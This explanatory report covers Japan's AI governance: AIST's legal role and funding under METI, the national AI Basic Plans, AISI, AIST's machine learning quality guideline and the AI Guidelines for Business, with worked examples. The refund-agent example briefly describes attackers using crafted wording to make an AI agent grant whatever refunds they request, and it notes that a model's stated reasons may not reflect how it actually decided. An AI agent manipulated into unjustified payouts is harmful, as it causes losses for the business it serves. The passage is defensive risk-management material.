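# AIST, METI and Japan's AI governance policy

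## Who makes Japan's AI policy and where AIST stands

The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) is a large Japanese public research institute for industrial technology. It answers to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which writes the country's main AI guidance for companies together with the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC). Since 2019 the government has steered AI mostly through strategies, plans and guidelines. The guidelines are soft law, meaning rules that people are expected to follow even though they have no legal force. They take a risk-based approach, in which a company matches its effort on safeguards to the severity and probability of harm. Parliament passed a general AI law, the AI Promotion Act, in 2025, and the government outlined a bill with penalties in November 2026, so the reliance on voluntary compliance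 is now in question.

Japan makes AI policy in a fairly fixed order. A headquarters of cabinet ministers settles a national plan, and the cabinet adopts it. The ministries then turn the plan into programmes and guidance, and research bodies such as AIST do technical work that the ministries want or pay for. The law defines AIST's place at the end of this process quite specifically.

### AIST under its minister

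AIST traces its origins to a geological survey office of 1882. It took its present form in April 2001, when the government merged 16 institutes of METI's predecessor ministry. It is legally a "national research and development agency", a category defined in the *独立行政法人通則法（抄）* (1999), the general law on Japan's arm's-length public agencies. Under this law, all such agencies do work that the public needs done reliably and that the state need not do itself, but that private firms might neglect. Research and development agencies work mainly in science and technology. The state sets their medium- to long-term goals, and they have "a certain" autonomy in how they pursue them.

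AIST's powers come from a separate statute, the *Act on the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology* (1999). Article 13 makes the METI minister the competent minister. Article 11, in the version that followed a 2007 amendment, gives a closed list of the institute's functions: industrial research, geological surveys, measurement standards, technical guidance and the spreading of results, training people who can manage technology, and incidental work. The list does not include rule-making. AIST's closest thing to a coercive power is a duty to carry out on-site inspections under the Measurement Act. Article 15 provides for a civil fine of up to 200,000 yen on the responsible officer if the institute does anything outside the list. AIST's technical guidance, such as its 2020 guideline on the quality of machine learning (the AIST quality guideline), is therefore advice,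 and a company that ignores it breaks no AIST rule.

The minister steers AIST through goals, a plan and evaluations. METI issues medium- to long-term goals, and AIST then writes a plan to meet them, which takes effect once the minister approves it. The current plan, *第６期中長期計画* (2025), or sixth medium- to long-term plan, runs from April 2025 to March 2032. The minister approved it on 31 March 2025 and approved an amended version on 2 April 2026. The minister evaluates the results, and the plan also provides for an interim evaluation, after which AIST is to adjust how it operates.

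The ministry can reshape AIST so thoroughly through these goals that it hardly needs to give daily orders. For the period from 2015 to 2020, AIST worked under a target of more than tripling its income from private companies in five years. By its own account, pursuing this target led research departments to compete with one another and close themselves off, which hindered joint work across fields. The next two plans were both meant to repair this, and the current one creates new centres separate from the research departments for that reason.

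Money runs along the same line. AIST earns some income from companies and from contract research, but its base is a yearly operating grant from the state, which officials calculate with a formula printed in the plan:

$$G(y)=\{(A(y-1)-\delta(y-1))\,\alpha\,\beta+B(y-1)\,\varepsilon\}\,\gamma+\delta(y)-C$$

G is the grant for year y. A is the previous year's grant-supported spending other than personnel, and B is the personnel part. δ covers one-off needs such as a move into a new building, and C is the income AIST expects from sources like bank interest. The coefficient α requires a saving of at least 1.36 percent a year, β follows consumer prices, and ε adjusts personnel costs. If prices and everything else stayed the same, applying α seven times would cut the non-personnel part by about 9 percent.

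Officials set γ, the "policy coefficient", each year after weighing AIST's research progress, its finances, new policy needs and the METI minister's evaluation, so the minister's opinion of AIST affects its funding. γ multiplies everything inside the braces. A value of about 1.014 is enough to cancel α's cut to the non-personnel part, while a lower one reduces the money for both salaries and projects.

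AIST had 3,082 full-time officers and staff at the start of the period and expects to have about the same number at the end, though it may add more if contract work requires it. It estimates salaries and allowances at 221.3 billion yen over the seven years, or about 31.6 billion a year, and building and equipment works at a further 105.8 billion. It may also take out short-term loans of up to 24.6 billion yen to avoid delaying pay and project bills if the state's grant arrives up to three months late.

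The main text of the plan covers AI only briefly. It lists AI as one of six priority technologies, alongside quantum technology, semiconductors, green technology, data-driven materials research and biomanufacturing. AIST is to research generative AI using ABCI, its AI computing facility. It is also to develop technology for building, running and gaining acceptance for "real-world" foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that work with the physical world as well as text. The passage on AI does not mention safety or quality by name, and the closest term is "acceptance".

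Two other parts of the plan matter more for governance. In the first, AIST commits to sending staff to the committees that write technical standards, planning for standards from the early stages of research, and counting such work in staff appraisals. In the second, it commits to taking part in policy-making by supplying technical information to the government, making proposals on government strategy, and joining in decision processes. The concrete examples are proposals on technology policy to METI and exchanges with the strategy centre of NEDO, the public agency that funds industrial research. METI's goals for the period also call for the ministry and the institute to share a common understanding and work more closely together, which suggests that METI wants AIST's advice, though it remains free to disregard it.

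### The bodies that decide, write, pay and test

The Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters is Japan's top AI policy body. The prime minister heads it, and every cabinet minister is a member. Its task is to coordinate AI policy across the government and check whether ministries carry out the national plan. On 12 September 2025, it created two supporting bodies: a council of the ministries concerned and an expert panel that hears outside opinion. The Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister, has its own AI policy office and leads most of the measures that involve several ministries.

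METI is responsible for industry, and its best-known work on AI governance is the AI Guidelines for Business, non-binding guidance that it issues with MIC. MIC, which is responsible for communications and local government, also leads cooperation with the countries that support the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 initiative on advanced AI that Japan began in 2023. NEDO funds research projects, including AIST's work on AI quality. It has no more authority over how companies use AI than AIST does, but its funding strongly influences which technical questions people in Japan work on.

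The AI Safety Institute (AISI) is responsible for testing. The government set it up in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), another agency under METI. The arrangement is a little awkward because IPA answers to one ministry, while AISI serves many and the Cabinet Office leads the effort to strengthen it. AIST is formally one of AISI's partner institutions, alongside the research institute RIKEN, the communications institute NICT and the National Institute of Informatics. This lets AIST contribute its expertise, but AIST is not in charge of the evaluations.

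The government has admitted that AISI is small. In the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), the first of two such plans, the cabinet promised to expand AISI's staff "immediately" to about twice the existing level. It used Britain's AI Security Institute as its benchmark, which had around 200 people and an initial budget of about £100 million in September 2025. The plan doesn't give AISI's starting headcount, so the size of the planned expansion is unclear, and it sets no date for reaching the British scale.

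Seven months later, the Cabinet Office's *Japan’s Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) called for further recruitment of people with technical expertise, but this time gave no multiple for the increase. It also expanded AISI's duties considerably. AISI is now to help write safety guidelines that cover AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks on their own), evaluate the most capable models with national security in mind, assess what models can do in cyberattack and defence, and collect reports of vulnerabilities and incidents from abroad. The government also committed to building a mechanism for using AISI's results in regulations, guidelines and the daily work of ministries. Neither plan includes a comparable mechanism for AIST's results. MIC, which was not listed under the corresponding item in 2025, joined the Cabinet Office and METI as a responsible ministry in 2026.

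### From AI Strategy 2019 to the second AI Basic Plan

The written strategies predate most of these institutions. In March 2019 the government's council for innovation strategy adopted the Human-Centered AI Society Principles, which both later plans still cite, and in June it followed them with AI Strategy 2019. That strategy focused mainly on building capacity through AI education for a broad population, stronger industry and a better-organised research system. METI shared in the industrial and research work, including a research theme on trustworthy, high-quality AI. The strategy named AIST's AI research centre as one of three core national centres, alongside those of RIKEN and NICT.

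AI Strategy 2021 updated the same programme and kept the three centres. AI Strategy 2022 shifted the emphasis towards using AI in society and added the goal of preparing for imminent crises such as pandemics and large natural disasters. METI continued to work on the industrial side. None of these strategies was based on an AI law. The ministers agreed on them and the ministries carried them out.

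The AI Promotion Act made it a legal requirement for the government to have an AI Basic Plan, and the cabinet adopted the first on 23 December 2025. The plan's English slogan is to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". The Japanese wording is more exact and means the country where it is easiest to develop and use AI. The plan responded to concern that Japan used AI little, invested little in it, and was falling further behind each year, even behind some smaller economies. It aimed to get people and offices using AI first, and then to develop AI in response to the problems they found. Trustworthiness was to be the selling point. On governance, the ministers continued to rely on encouragement, with the government publishing guidelines and companies taking "voluntary initiatives" to follow them.

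Each measure in the plan carries the names of the ministries responsible, with a mark for the lead, so METI's share is easy to count. It was the only named ministry for five measures:

- the introduction of AI in small and medium-sized companies
- support for the first business users of "physical AI", meaning AI that moves robots and other machines
- energy-efficient foundation models
- production capacity and supply chains for AI infrastructure
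- Japan's part in international AI standards at the joint committee of the standards bodies ISO and IEC

METI led on four more: AI semiconductors, the reorganisation of companies around AI, the revision of the national standard for digital skills, and civil liability for damage caused by AI. It shared many others, including the domestic guidelines and the strengthening of AISI, both led by the Cabinet Office. Most of its assignments are industrial policy, which reflects its role as a ministry for growth that also writes guidance on risk.

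The government had promised to revise the plan every year in principle, but it did so sooner. The cabinet approved the second plan on 14 July 2026, citing the rapid spread of AI agents (MLex, *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty*, 2026). By then, 180,000 government employees were using the state's own generative AI service, but Japan had fallen further behind faster-growing countries in AI use and private investment up to 2025.

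The second plan aims at an "AI transformation", in which organisations rethink how they work and make decisions, assuming that AI is available. It concentrates on physical AI and on "vertical AI", systems for one field that draw on the experience of its workplaces. It also adds a goal of AI sovereignty, meaning not depending too heavily on any one country or company. *ＡＩ政策の現状* (2026), a Cabinet Office slide deck on the state of AI policy from the same month, makes an economic case that is familiar in Japan. It reports that the working-age population outside Tokyo had shrunk by about a fifth in 30 years, or some 15 million people, while real wages per head had risen by about 3 percent, against about 50 percent in the United States.

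Risk received more attention than it had in December. Ministers now spoke of "responsible agile governance", which meant repeatedly assessing risks, acting, checking the results and revising the rules instead of following fixed procedures. They wanted laws and guidelines, controls built into the technology, and management inside organisations to work together. They also promised to keep reviewing the AI Promotion Act.

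METI's list changed along with the aims. It is now the only named ministry for six measures, not counting a repeated one. The work on international standards stays, and most of the new items concern data technology, data centres, robot makers and a foundation model for physical AI. METI also leads on four others: semiconductors, the first uses of physical AI, regional businesses and the reorganisation of companies. In 2025 it led the work on civil liability for damage from AI, but in 2026 the corresponding item, on how to divide responsibility when AI infringes rights or causes damage, belongs to the Cabinet Office with unnamed "relevant ministries". This transfer matters because liability was among the few items on METI's earlier list that could lead to legal consequences for companies.

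Neither plan mentions AIST, in the English translations or in the full Japanese texts that went before the Headquarters, both of which are Cabinet Office documents titled *人工知能基本計画（案）*. Much of this absence is due to the plans' format, so it is not necessarily a demotion from 2019, when the strategy included AIST's centre. The plans assign work to ministries and government agencies and generally don't mention research institutes, with the exception of AISI. RIKEN is missing too, although both plans call for a successor to Fugaku, the supercomputer that RIKEN operates.

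Several of METI's tasks nevertheless fall within AIST's work. METI alone is responsible for Japan's part in AI standards at ISO and IEC, and AIST has committed in its plan to sending people to standards committees. METI also shares responsibility for building facilities to test the performance and trustworthiness of AI. AIST can take on such work only if METI involves it, either through the institute's goals and grant or through a project that NEDO funds.

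## How AIST's research becomes guidance and reaches policy

The AIST quality guideline is the clearest case of the institute's research becoming advice for companies and material for other agencies. Yoshiki Seo, who launched the project at AIST, described the commercial problem that prompted it in the slide deck *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドラインとエコシステムの構築について* (2024). Companies that built AI systems had no accepted way to show that their products were good enough. Customers hesitated to buy, developers faced open-ended blame when something went wrong, and careful firms gained no advantage because they could not prove their care.

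The usual methods for checking software don't help much with trained models. With an ordinary program, engineers work out in advance what can happen, write rules for it, and test the program against them. Seo gives the counterexample of a program that finds cats in pictures. Nobody can write down what a cat looks like in every light and from every angle, so engineers train a model on examples. The model may work well, but they have no specification to test it against.

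### From a NEDO commission to four editions

NEDO commissioned the work as part of a larger AI programme, under a contract that ran from fiscal 2018 to fiscal 2023. METI has paid for it directly since fiscal 2024. AIST runs the expert committee that writes the guideline, and Seo listed 16 organisations with members on the committee. Thirteen were companies, including Toyota, Denso, Honda's research arm, Hitachi, Fujitsu, NEC and IBM Japan. The other three were Keio University, Tokyo University of Science and the National Institute of Informatics, whose Shin Nakajima chaired the committee.

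According to the foreword to AIST's *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドライン 第4版* (2023), the fourth edition, the members contributed as individual engineers and did not speak for their employers, so their participation does not establish broad industrial backing. The foreword also confirms that the guideline is non-binding. Provisions labelled "normative" are requirements only for companies that have chosen to follow it.

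The committee widened the scope of AIST's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* with each edition. The publication dates below come from the guideline's web page, and the descriptions of the changes come from Seo's slides.

| Edition | Japanese version | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 June 2020 | Covered risk avoidance and performance, with 8 internal properties to check |
| Second | 5 July 2021 | Added fairness and some security; 9 internal properties |
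| Third | 2 August 2022 | Added privacy and treated security in full |
| Fourth | 12 December 2023 | Brought everything into one system; 14 internal properties |

English versions of the first three editions followed within eight months of the Japanese ones.

### From what users need to what developers check

The method divides quality into three layers. "Quality in use" is what the user needs from the whole product, such as a self-driving car that doesn't hit things. "External quality" is what the machine-learning component must do for the product, such as recognising objects in all the weather and light the car will drive in. "Internal quality" covers what developers can inspect or build in, such as whether the training data include rain at night. Developers improve internal quality to achieve external quality, which in turn supports quality in use.

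AIST warns that external quality cannot always be measured directly. A level is therefore closer to a grade for the care developers took than to a measured failure rate, and companies should not advertise it as a measured rate.

The fourth edition has five external qualities. One of them, risk avoidance, covers both injury and economic loss and has seven "AI safety levels" (AISL): 0, 0.1, 0.2, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Levels 1 to 4 roughly match the safety integrity levels (SIL) of IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electronic control systems. That standard puts everything below SIL 1 into a single class, which would include many smart devices and online services, so AIST split that class into levels 0, 0.1 and 0.2.

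Performance, fairness and privacy each have levels from 0 to 2. For example, performance is at level 2 if a contract makes a certain accuracy a condition of acceptance, and at level 1 if the parties only aim for that accuracy. AI security has no levels of its own, because its purpose is to protect the other four from attack. The list doesn't include explainability, which AIST regards as one means of achieving quality. AIST points out that even a fully explained program can fail in a complicated environment.

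Developers then turn to the 14 internal properties, which fall into five groups:

- the design work: analysing the problem, the conditions of use and the data that these call for
- the datasets: coverage of each situation, a realistic overall mix, the soundness of individual items, and any special needs of fairness or privacy
- the model: correct results on known data, stable results on new data, and special needs again
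- the software around the model: its general reliability and protection against problems that data and model cannot solve
- operation: monitoring and records, and keeping quality up as conditions change

For most of these properties, the guideline sets three grades of requirement. AISL 0.1 requires at least the first grade, AISL 0.2 at least the second, and AISL 1 the third. AIST left the extra requirements for AISL 2 and above to future work, and for AISL 3 and 4 it tells developers to redesign the whole system so that less depends on the machine-learning part. The method is therefore complete only for small and moderate dangers, and the most dangerous uses still rely on older safety engineering.

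### A worked example: people near a factory machine

Suppose that a camera watches the floor around a slow robot arm. A trained model looks for people in the images, and the controller stops the arm when the model finds one. The worst injury that the engineers expect is a broken hand that will heal. A worker at a console can see the area and can stop the arm by hand. (The machine and all the figures for it are invented.)

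AIST has developers ask first whether an existing safety standard applies, which will often be the case in a real factory. If IEC 61508 gives a safety function SIL 1, for instance, the developer carries this over as AISL 1. Otherwise the level comes from AIST's table for injuries, shown here without the row for no expected harm:

| Worst expected injury | Nobody can prevent it in time | A person watches and can prevent it | A person must confirm or operate every time |
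|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Existing standard first | Existing standard first | Existing standard first |
| Lasting disability | Existing standard first | AISL 2 | AISL 1 |
| Serious injury | Existing standard first | AISL 1 | AISL 0.2 |
| Minor injury | AISL 1 | AISL 0.2 | AISL 0.1 |
| Minor injury that the victim can easily avoid | AISL 0.2 | AISL 0.2 | AISL 0.1 |

A broken hand is a serious injury and a person is watching, so the system is at AISL 1. If the company moves the worker at the console elsewhere, the case shifts one column to the left, where the table gives no number. A false alarm also costs money because it stops the line, but AIST's separate table for economic risk puts a minor loss under supervision at only AISL 0.2, so the higher level, AISL 1, applies.

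The company can lower the requirement for the model by adding a conventional safeguard, such as a laser scanner with an ordinary program that stops the arm whenever anything comes within a metre, whatever the model outputs. If established methods can assure the quality of that program, AIST allows the requirement to drop by one level, here to AISL 0.2.

If the company does without the scanner, AISL 1 leads to roughly the following work:

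- Engineers analyse the hazards with established methods such as fault trees, which trace an accident back to its possible causes. They also study earlier systems, their own and other people's, and record why they kept or dropped each risk.
- They list the conditions that could affect detection, such as lighting, posture and clothing, and decide which combinations the data must include.
- They estimate in advance how much data each combination needs, then check that the images within it are varied, so that "crouching at night" doesn't turn out to be one person photographed 500 times.
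- They write a labelling policy (does a hand behind a pallet count as a person?), have labels checked, and assess the risk that somebody has tampered with the data.
- They fix the pass mark and the tolerable errors before testing, test with both real and altered images, and connect these tests to the tests of the whole machine.
- Once the arm is in service, they keep records and watch for changes such as new uniforms, and they make sure that retraining doesn't make the model worse.

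The number of combinations in the second item grows quickly. Three kinds of lighting, four postures, three kinds of clothing, three distances, a body that is either partly hidden or not, and a lens that is either clean or dirty give 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 432 combinations. AIST borrows pairwise coverage from software testing, which requires every pair of values to appear somewhere in the data. This example has only 119 such pairs, and a single image covers 15 of them. But pairwise coverage can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as a crouching person in dark clothes at night. At the third grade, engineers therefore have to choose and justify their own criterion, and they may require every combination of three values.

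Rare events cause a different difficulty. In AIST's example, an event happens once in a million times and the model needs 100 examples of it, so a dataset with a natural mix would have to contain 100 million items. Developers of a safety system will normally add extra examples of the rare event instead, even though this can make the model less accurate in ordinary situations. A shop in Tokyo that forecasts sales would keep the natural mix and accept poor forecasts for the one or two snowy days a year.

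AIST treats a detector that misses short people as a problem of risk avoidance rather than fairness, because the detector fails to handle varied inputs. This is sensible, since a developer could in principle meet a fairness target by making the detector worse at detecting tall people.

At AISL 1, developers have to guarantee a degree of stability for inputs that are not in their datasets, which they could not routinely do when the fourth edition came out. AIST mentions two kinds of technique for this: proofs that no small change to a given input will cause the model to make an error, and statistical upper limits on the model's error with new data. It adds that both are still at the research stage. At AISL 0.2, developers only need to record how well the model withstood deliberately misleading inputs.

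Ordinary testing cannot fill this gap. Suppose that the company runs 3,000 independent trials in which a person approaches the arm, and the model never misses. If the true miss rate is p, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p) to the power of 3,000. Setting this at 5 percent gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence:

$$(1-p)^{3000}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/3000}\approx 0.001$$

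The company can claim a miss rate of at most about 0.1 percent. At 200 approaches a day, that would still allow one miss every five days on average. Lowering the limit to 0.01 percent would take about 30,000 trials without a miss.

The claim also holds only for conditions like those in the trials. If 60 of the 3,000 trials involved somebody crouching in poor light, the limit for that situation is about 5 percent, and the trials give no limit for smoke or a new uniform. Also, 3,000 video frames of the same six workers don't count as 3,000 independent trials. This is a good reason for AIST to emphasize the early analysis. If engineers overlook a condition at the start, it will probably be missing from both the training and test data, and they may discover it only when the machine is running.

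### Generative AI and use in companies

AIST wrote the guideline mainly for supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known correct answers. Generative AI doesn't fit this approach well, and the committee published an annex about it on the same day as the guideline's fourth edition. The annex, AIST's *機械学習品質マネジメントにおけるAIの新潮流への対応* (2023), deals with two main problems. The first is that one company trains a foundation model without knowing what the service built on it will be for, and another company builds that service without being able to inspect or change the training.

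The second is that a generative model can reproduce its training data almost word for word, including personal information, trade secrets and copyrighted work. AIST considers these risks present in every use, but whether an inaccurate or offensive answer matters depends on the service. For example, an expert who uses a model to collect ideas can tolerate some invented facts.

AIST recommends dividing the work between the service developer and the foundation model's developer. The service developer remains primarily responsible to users and should, where possible, choose a foundation model whose developer discloses enough about its data and quality checks. The advice is reasonable, but it gives the service developer little leverage if no suitable supplier discloses enough. The committee acknowledged that society still had to agree on who should bear which costs and responsibilities.

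Six months later, Seo said more bluntly that the existing guideline could not be applied to generative AI or foundation models. AIST planned to publish a first guideline for them in fiscal 2024, aimed at companies that build systems on such models. The gap also matters for policy because foundation models are central to the AI agents and physical AI in the second AI Basic Plan.

There is little evidence of how companies use the guideline. AIST expects them to write it into development contracts, base cost estimates on it, and cite it when they declare that their products meet a certain standard. A common type of contract requires the developer to reach a given accuracy on data that the client supplies. AIST warns that the client is then responsible for whether the data suit the product, and that a client without the skills to judge this should explicitly pay for help.

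Seo's slides do not show how many companies follow the guideline, but they list practical problems that give an idea of what was holding companies back. The first was how far a company has to go before it has done enough. Others included how to show conformity with international standards, how to adapt the guideline to particular industries and to large language models, and how to reduce the work of checking. These are basic questions to have open after four years and four editions, and they suggest that many firms found the guideline hard to apply without help. AIST proposed an association of companies, provisionally called the AIQM Initiative, to share good practice, write handbooks and give members free advice.

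### How far the work has travelled

The best-documented way AIST's research reaches public guidance is through the AI Safety Institute (AISI). AISI wrote its *Data Quality Management Guidebook* (2026) jointly with data experts at IPA and first published it in March 2025. The guidebook lists the AIST guideline in its references. An appendix to the May 2026 version summarises the guideline's fourth edition, explains the three layers of quality, and reproduces two of AIST's diagrams with credit.

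The borrowing is also fairly limited. The appendix mentions AIST's target levels but leaves out the tables that turn a danger into a list of checks, which are the most distinctive part of the method. AISI takes its list of 24 data characteristics, such as accuracy, completeness and traceability, from two international standards, ISO/IEC 25012 and ISO/IEC 5259-2. AIST also uses the first of these in its chapter on sound data, so a common source explains any shared terms for data quality better than influence from AIST does. The guidebook is no more binding than the guideline.

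International standards are a second route, and potentially a more important one, given METI's role in them. According to Seo, AIST contributed its classification of internal properties to ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI published in January 2024. Japan provided the editor. This is the contributor's own account, though it is specific enough to check against the drafts. A technical report is also the weakest of the three types of document Seo describes, below technical specifications and full international standards, and it informs engineers without setting requirements for them. A follow-up specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was in preparation by mid-2024, and a traceable contribution to its text would be stronger evidence of AIST's influence on standards. So far, the influence of standards on AIST is better documented, since AIST modelled its upper safety levels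 on IEC 61508.

There is weaker evidence that AIST shaped the AI Guidelines for Business, the guidance that matters most to companies. AISI places them at the top of Japan's guides on AI quality, above more specialised guides that companies choose from according to their purpose. Work like AIST's fits naturally among the specialised guides, but that doesn't show that AIST influenced the guidelines themselves. The guidelines' principles and AIST's external qualities both include safety, fairness, privacy and security, but these concerns are so common in AI policy that the overlap is very weak evidence of influence.

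Even a direct citation would carry limited weight in the appendix, which METI and Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) use for practical examples. Version 1.1 of the *AI Guidelines for Business Appendix* (2025) states that companies need not carry out everything in it. A reference there can bring AIST's method to a company's attention, but the company can still use another.

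Similarities between AIST's guideline and foreign documents also don't prove that AIST influenced them. AIST observed that its guideline broadly agrees with the AI risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency, and with a catalogue from Germany's Fraunhofer institute for intelligent analysis. All three give the service developer primary responsibility, derive technical targets from the intended use, and rely on records to earn trust. AIST's first edition predates the NIST framework by two and a half years, but quality engineers had worked this way long before either was published. Comments from AIST on a NIST draft would show that it tried to influence the text. Proof that it succeeded would require a change in a later draft that closely matched a comment.

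## How a company applies the AI Guidelines for Business

In April 2024 METI and MIC merged three earlier guidelines into the AI Guidelines for Business. *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について*, by METI official 飯野 (2024), dates the three to July 2017, August 2019 and January 2022. The first two were MIC's, one on developing AI and one on using it. The third was METI's, on how a company should organise itself to put AI principles into practice. According to MIC and METI's *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (2026), MIC's guidelines were used for the principles and the tasks for each kind of company, and METI's for the structure of the part on governance. The underlying values come from the Human-Centered AI Society Principles of 2019.

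The current version is MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026), which One Asia Lawyers Group (2026) listed as the latest in August 2026. Its 41 pages cover aims and principles, and a much longer appendix covers methods and examples. The guidelines are meant for everyone who develops, provides or uses AI in the course of business, including public bodies, but not for private users or companies that only supply data.

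### From a role to a list of tasks

A company first works out its role. An AI developer builds and trains models and AI systems. An AI provider builds AI into an application, product or business process and supplies it to others. An AI business user uses the result in its business. One company can hold several roles, and its departments can hold different ones.

MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.0* (2024) uses the example of an unstaffed convenience store, where AI recognises what customers take and charges them as they leave. The company that developed the recognition system is the AI developer. The chain is the AI provider, through its system department and store division, and the individual stores are AI business users. The shoppers are "non-business users". The Guidelines give them no tasks, but companies are supposed to consider their interests.

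Generative AI has made the roles harder to tell apart, and version 1.2 settles some of the unclear cases. A company that fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further) and then offers a service built on it is both a developer and a provider. Connecting a model to a database so that it can look up answers is a provider's task. A provider that writes its service with an AI coding tool is also a business user. The law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026) advises companies to judge their role by how they use AI and not to treat that role as fixed.

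Next, the company reads ten common principles. Seven are for each company to carry out itself:

- human-centricity, which includes human rights, dignity and protection from manipulation
- safety
- fairness
- privacy
- security
- transparency
- accountability

The other three are education, fair competition and innovation, which companies are to pursue together with society. A table then adds 12 items for developers (not counting one that their column repeats), 11 for providers and 7 for business users. Each item has a code. For example, P-5) ii is the provider's second item on security, about handling vulnerabilities. A dash in a cell means that the common principle applies without additions. A business user has a short list of its own but still has to read all ten principles.

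Companies should also read the items for the neighbouring roles, because many of their own tasks depend on tasks assigned to those roles. A provider, for example, has to keep its service within the range of uses the developer expected, which it can do only if the developer has stated that range.

### Agile governance as a cycle

The lists don't tell a company how much to do. For that, the ministries rely on agile governance, because they think that AI and its surroundings change too quickly for any fixed procedure to stay suitable. The company goes through these steps:

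1. It analyses the benefits and risks of the system over its whole life, along with public acceptance and the company's own experience with AI.
2. It decides whether to go ahead at all. If it does, it sets governance goals, often in the form of an "AI policy", that fit its business aims.
3. It designs a management system to reach those goals, meaning people, procedures and technical controls, and then runs it. It also explains the goals and the state of the work to people outside.
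4. It monitors whether the management system works and improves it.
5. It repeats the risk analysis when conditions change, for instance because of a new law, and revises the goals if necessary.

The process has two loops. In step 4 the company corrects how it pursues its goals, and in step 5 it can change the goals or withdraw the system.

For the first step, Oh-Ebashi recommends grading each use of AI as high, medium or low risk and designing the response in stages. The grade depends on the purpose, the people affected, and the size and probability of the harm. For help with grading, Version 1.2 refers companies to a report by Japan's AI Governance Association and the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, but it doesn't impose its own list.

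MIC and METI's *Outline of “AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.2”* (2026) divides the cycle into 14 "behavioural goals", each with practice guidelines and hypothetical examples. Goal 3-1, for example, is to measure how far a system departs from the company's governance goals and to narrow the gap. The appendix also describes how ten companies and the city of Kobe organise their AI governance. Most of the companies are technology or electronics firms, such as NEC, Fujitsu and IBM, so a medium-sized firm in another industry may find their committees hard to copy.

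The last aids are a checklist and a worksheet. The checklist condenses the main text and shows a company which tasks it has covered. The company uses the worksheet to decide how to do the rest. It names a person responsible before starting, writes down its measures, and sets a date for reviewing them. The ministries expect companies to adapt both forms to their own business. They have published the forms only in Japanese, which is inconvenient for foreign suppliers whose Japanese customers ask them to fill one in. The appendix also lists the AIST quality guideline as a reference for more technical methods.

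### A worked example: an agent that grants refunds

Suppose that an online retailer wants an AI agent to handle refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order and pays the refund if the claim seems justified. Company A trained the language model and is the AI developer. Company B built the refund service on that model and is the AI provider. The retailer is the AI business user, and its customers are non-business users. If the retailer built the service itself using A's model, it would be provider as well as user, and if it also fine-tuned the model it would hold all three roles. (The companies and all the figures are invented.)

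The retailer receives 10,000 refund requests a month. In a trial, the agent wrongly granted 0.5 percent of requests, at a cost of 8,000 yen each. At that rate, it would wrongly grant 50 refunds a month, and the retailer would lose 50 × 8,000 = 400,000 yen.

The retailer considers letting the agent pay out at most 5,000 yen on any request and requiring an employee to approve anything above that. If there are still 50 wrong refunds, the agent's mistakes now cost at most 50 × 5,000 = 250,000 yen. But the number of wrong refunds could rise, because customers may learn that the agent pays small sums easily and make more false claims. At 80 wrong refunds of 5,000 yen, the loss would be back to 400,000 yen. Employees will also approve some bad claims, which the calculation leaves out.

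None of these figures comes from the Guidelines, but the principles give reasons for the cap and for two other controls:

| Control | Basis in the Guidelines | What the retailer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on automatic refunds | Safety: analyse risks to property and keep the AI under control. Security advice for agents: give them only the permissions they need | The amount, and whether to limit the daily total too |
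| Logging | Transparency: keep records of inputs, outputs and the grounds for decisions. Accountability: make decisions traceable | What to record, how long to keep it and who checks it |
| Human approval | Safety: allow people to step in. Fairness: consider human intervention so that AI does not decide alone | Which requests need approval, and how much time employees get for each |

The Guidelines do not require any of these controls. Under the safety principle, a company can respond to a risk by avoiding, reducing, transferring or accepting it. The retailer could therefore decide that 400,000 yen a month is an ordinary cost of business, record its reasons and leave the agent uncapped. It would be hard to show that this went against the Guidelines.

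It might even have a reasonable argument. If 1,000 requests a month exceed the cap and an employee who costs 2,000 yen an hour spends five minutes on each, the work takes about 83 hours and costs about 167,000 yen a month. That is more than the 150,000 yen the cap saves on everyday mistakes.

The stronger reason for the cap is that it limits rare, large losses. Somebody may find wording that makes the agent approve whatever they ask for, and the ministries included attacks in ordinary language among the risks they added in version 1.2. An attacker who obtained 100 refunds of 50,000 yen in one night would take 5 million yen, whereas the cap would limit 100 refunds to a total of 500,000 yen. A limit on the daily total would reduce the loss further, since the cap applies only to single payments. A retailer that looked only at its average monthly loss would miss this risk, which is a good reason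 to follow the Guidelines and consider severity as well as probability.

For each refund, a useful log would contain the customer's message, the order data that the agent saw and each action it took, as well as the agent's own explanation. The explanation alone is not enough. MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026), a set of slides on the draft of version 1.2, warns developers that the reasons a language model gives are merely plausible and do not explain how it reached its decision. The slides also advise business users to check an agent's history of operations regularly, but don't suggest an interval.

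Human approval can fail in a similar way. An employee who sees "refund recommended" 50 times an hour will soon start approving requests without reading them. The ministries call this automation bias. They suggest training people and having them think through the grounds for a decision before they approve it. The retailer could also mix in some requests with known answers to see whether employees catch the bad ones, although this idea isn't in the Guidelines.

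The cap does not protect customers whose valid claims the agent refuses. The retailer would have to measure these wrongful refusals separately and check whether they affect some groups more than others, such as customers who write in imperfect Japanese. Business users are also expected to run a help desk at a reasonable level. If the retailer uses AI output to evaluate an individual, for instance by scoring customers for suspected fraud, it should tell that person, have a human make the judgement, and explain the judgement on request. The text does not specify whether an ordinary refusal counts as such an evaluation.

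The three companies divide the work roughly as follows. A tells B what the model does badly and keeps development records. B builds the cap, the approval screen and the logs, restricts which systems the agent can reach, and writes the terms of service. The retailer sets the amounts, stays within B's terms, checks the logs and answers customers. The companies should agree in their contracts who is responsible for what, including losses from wrong refunds.

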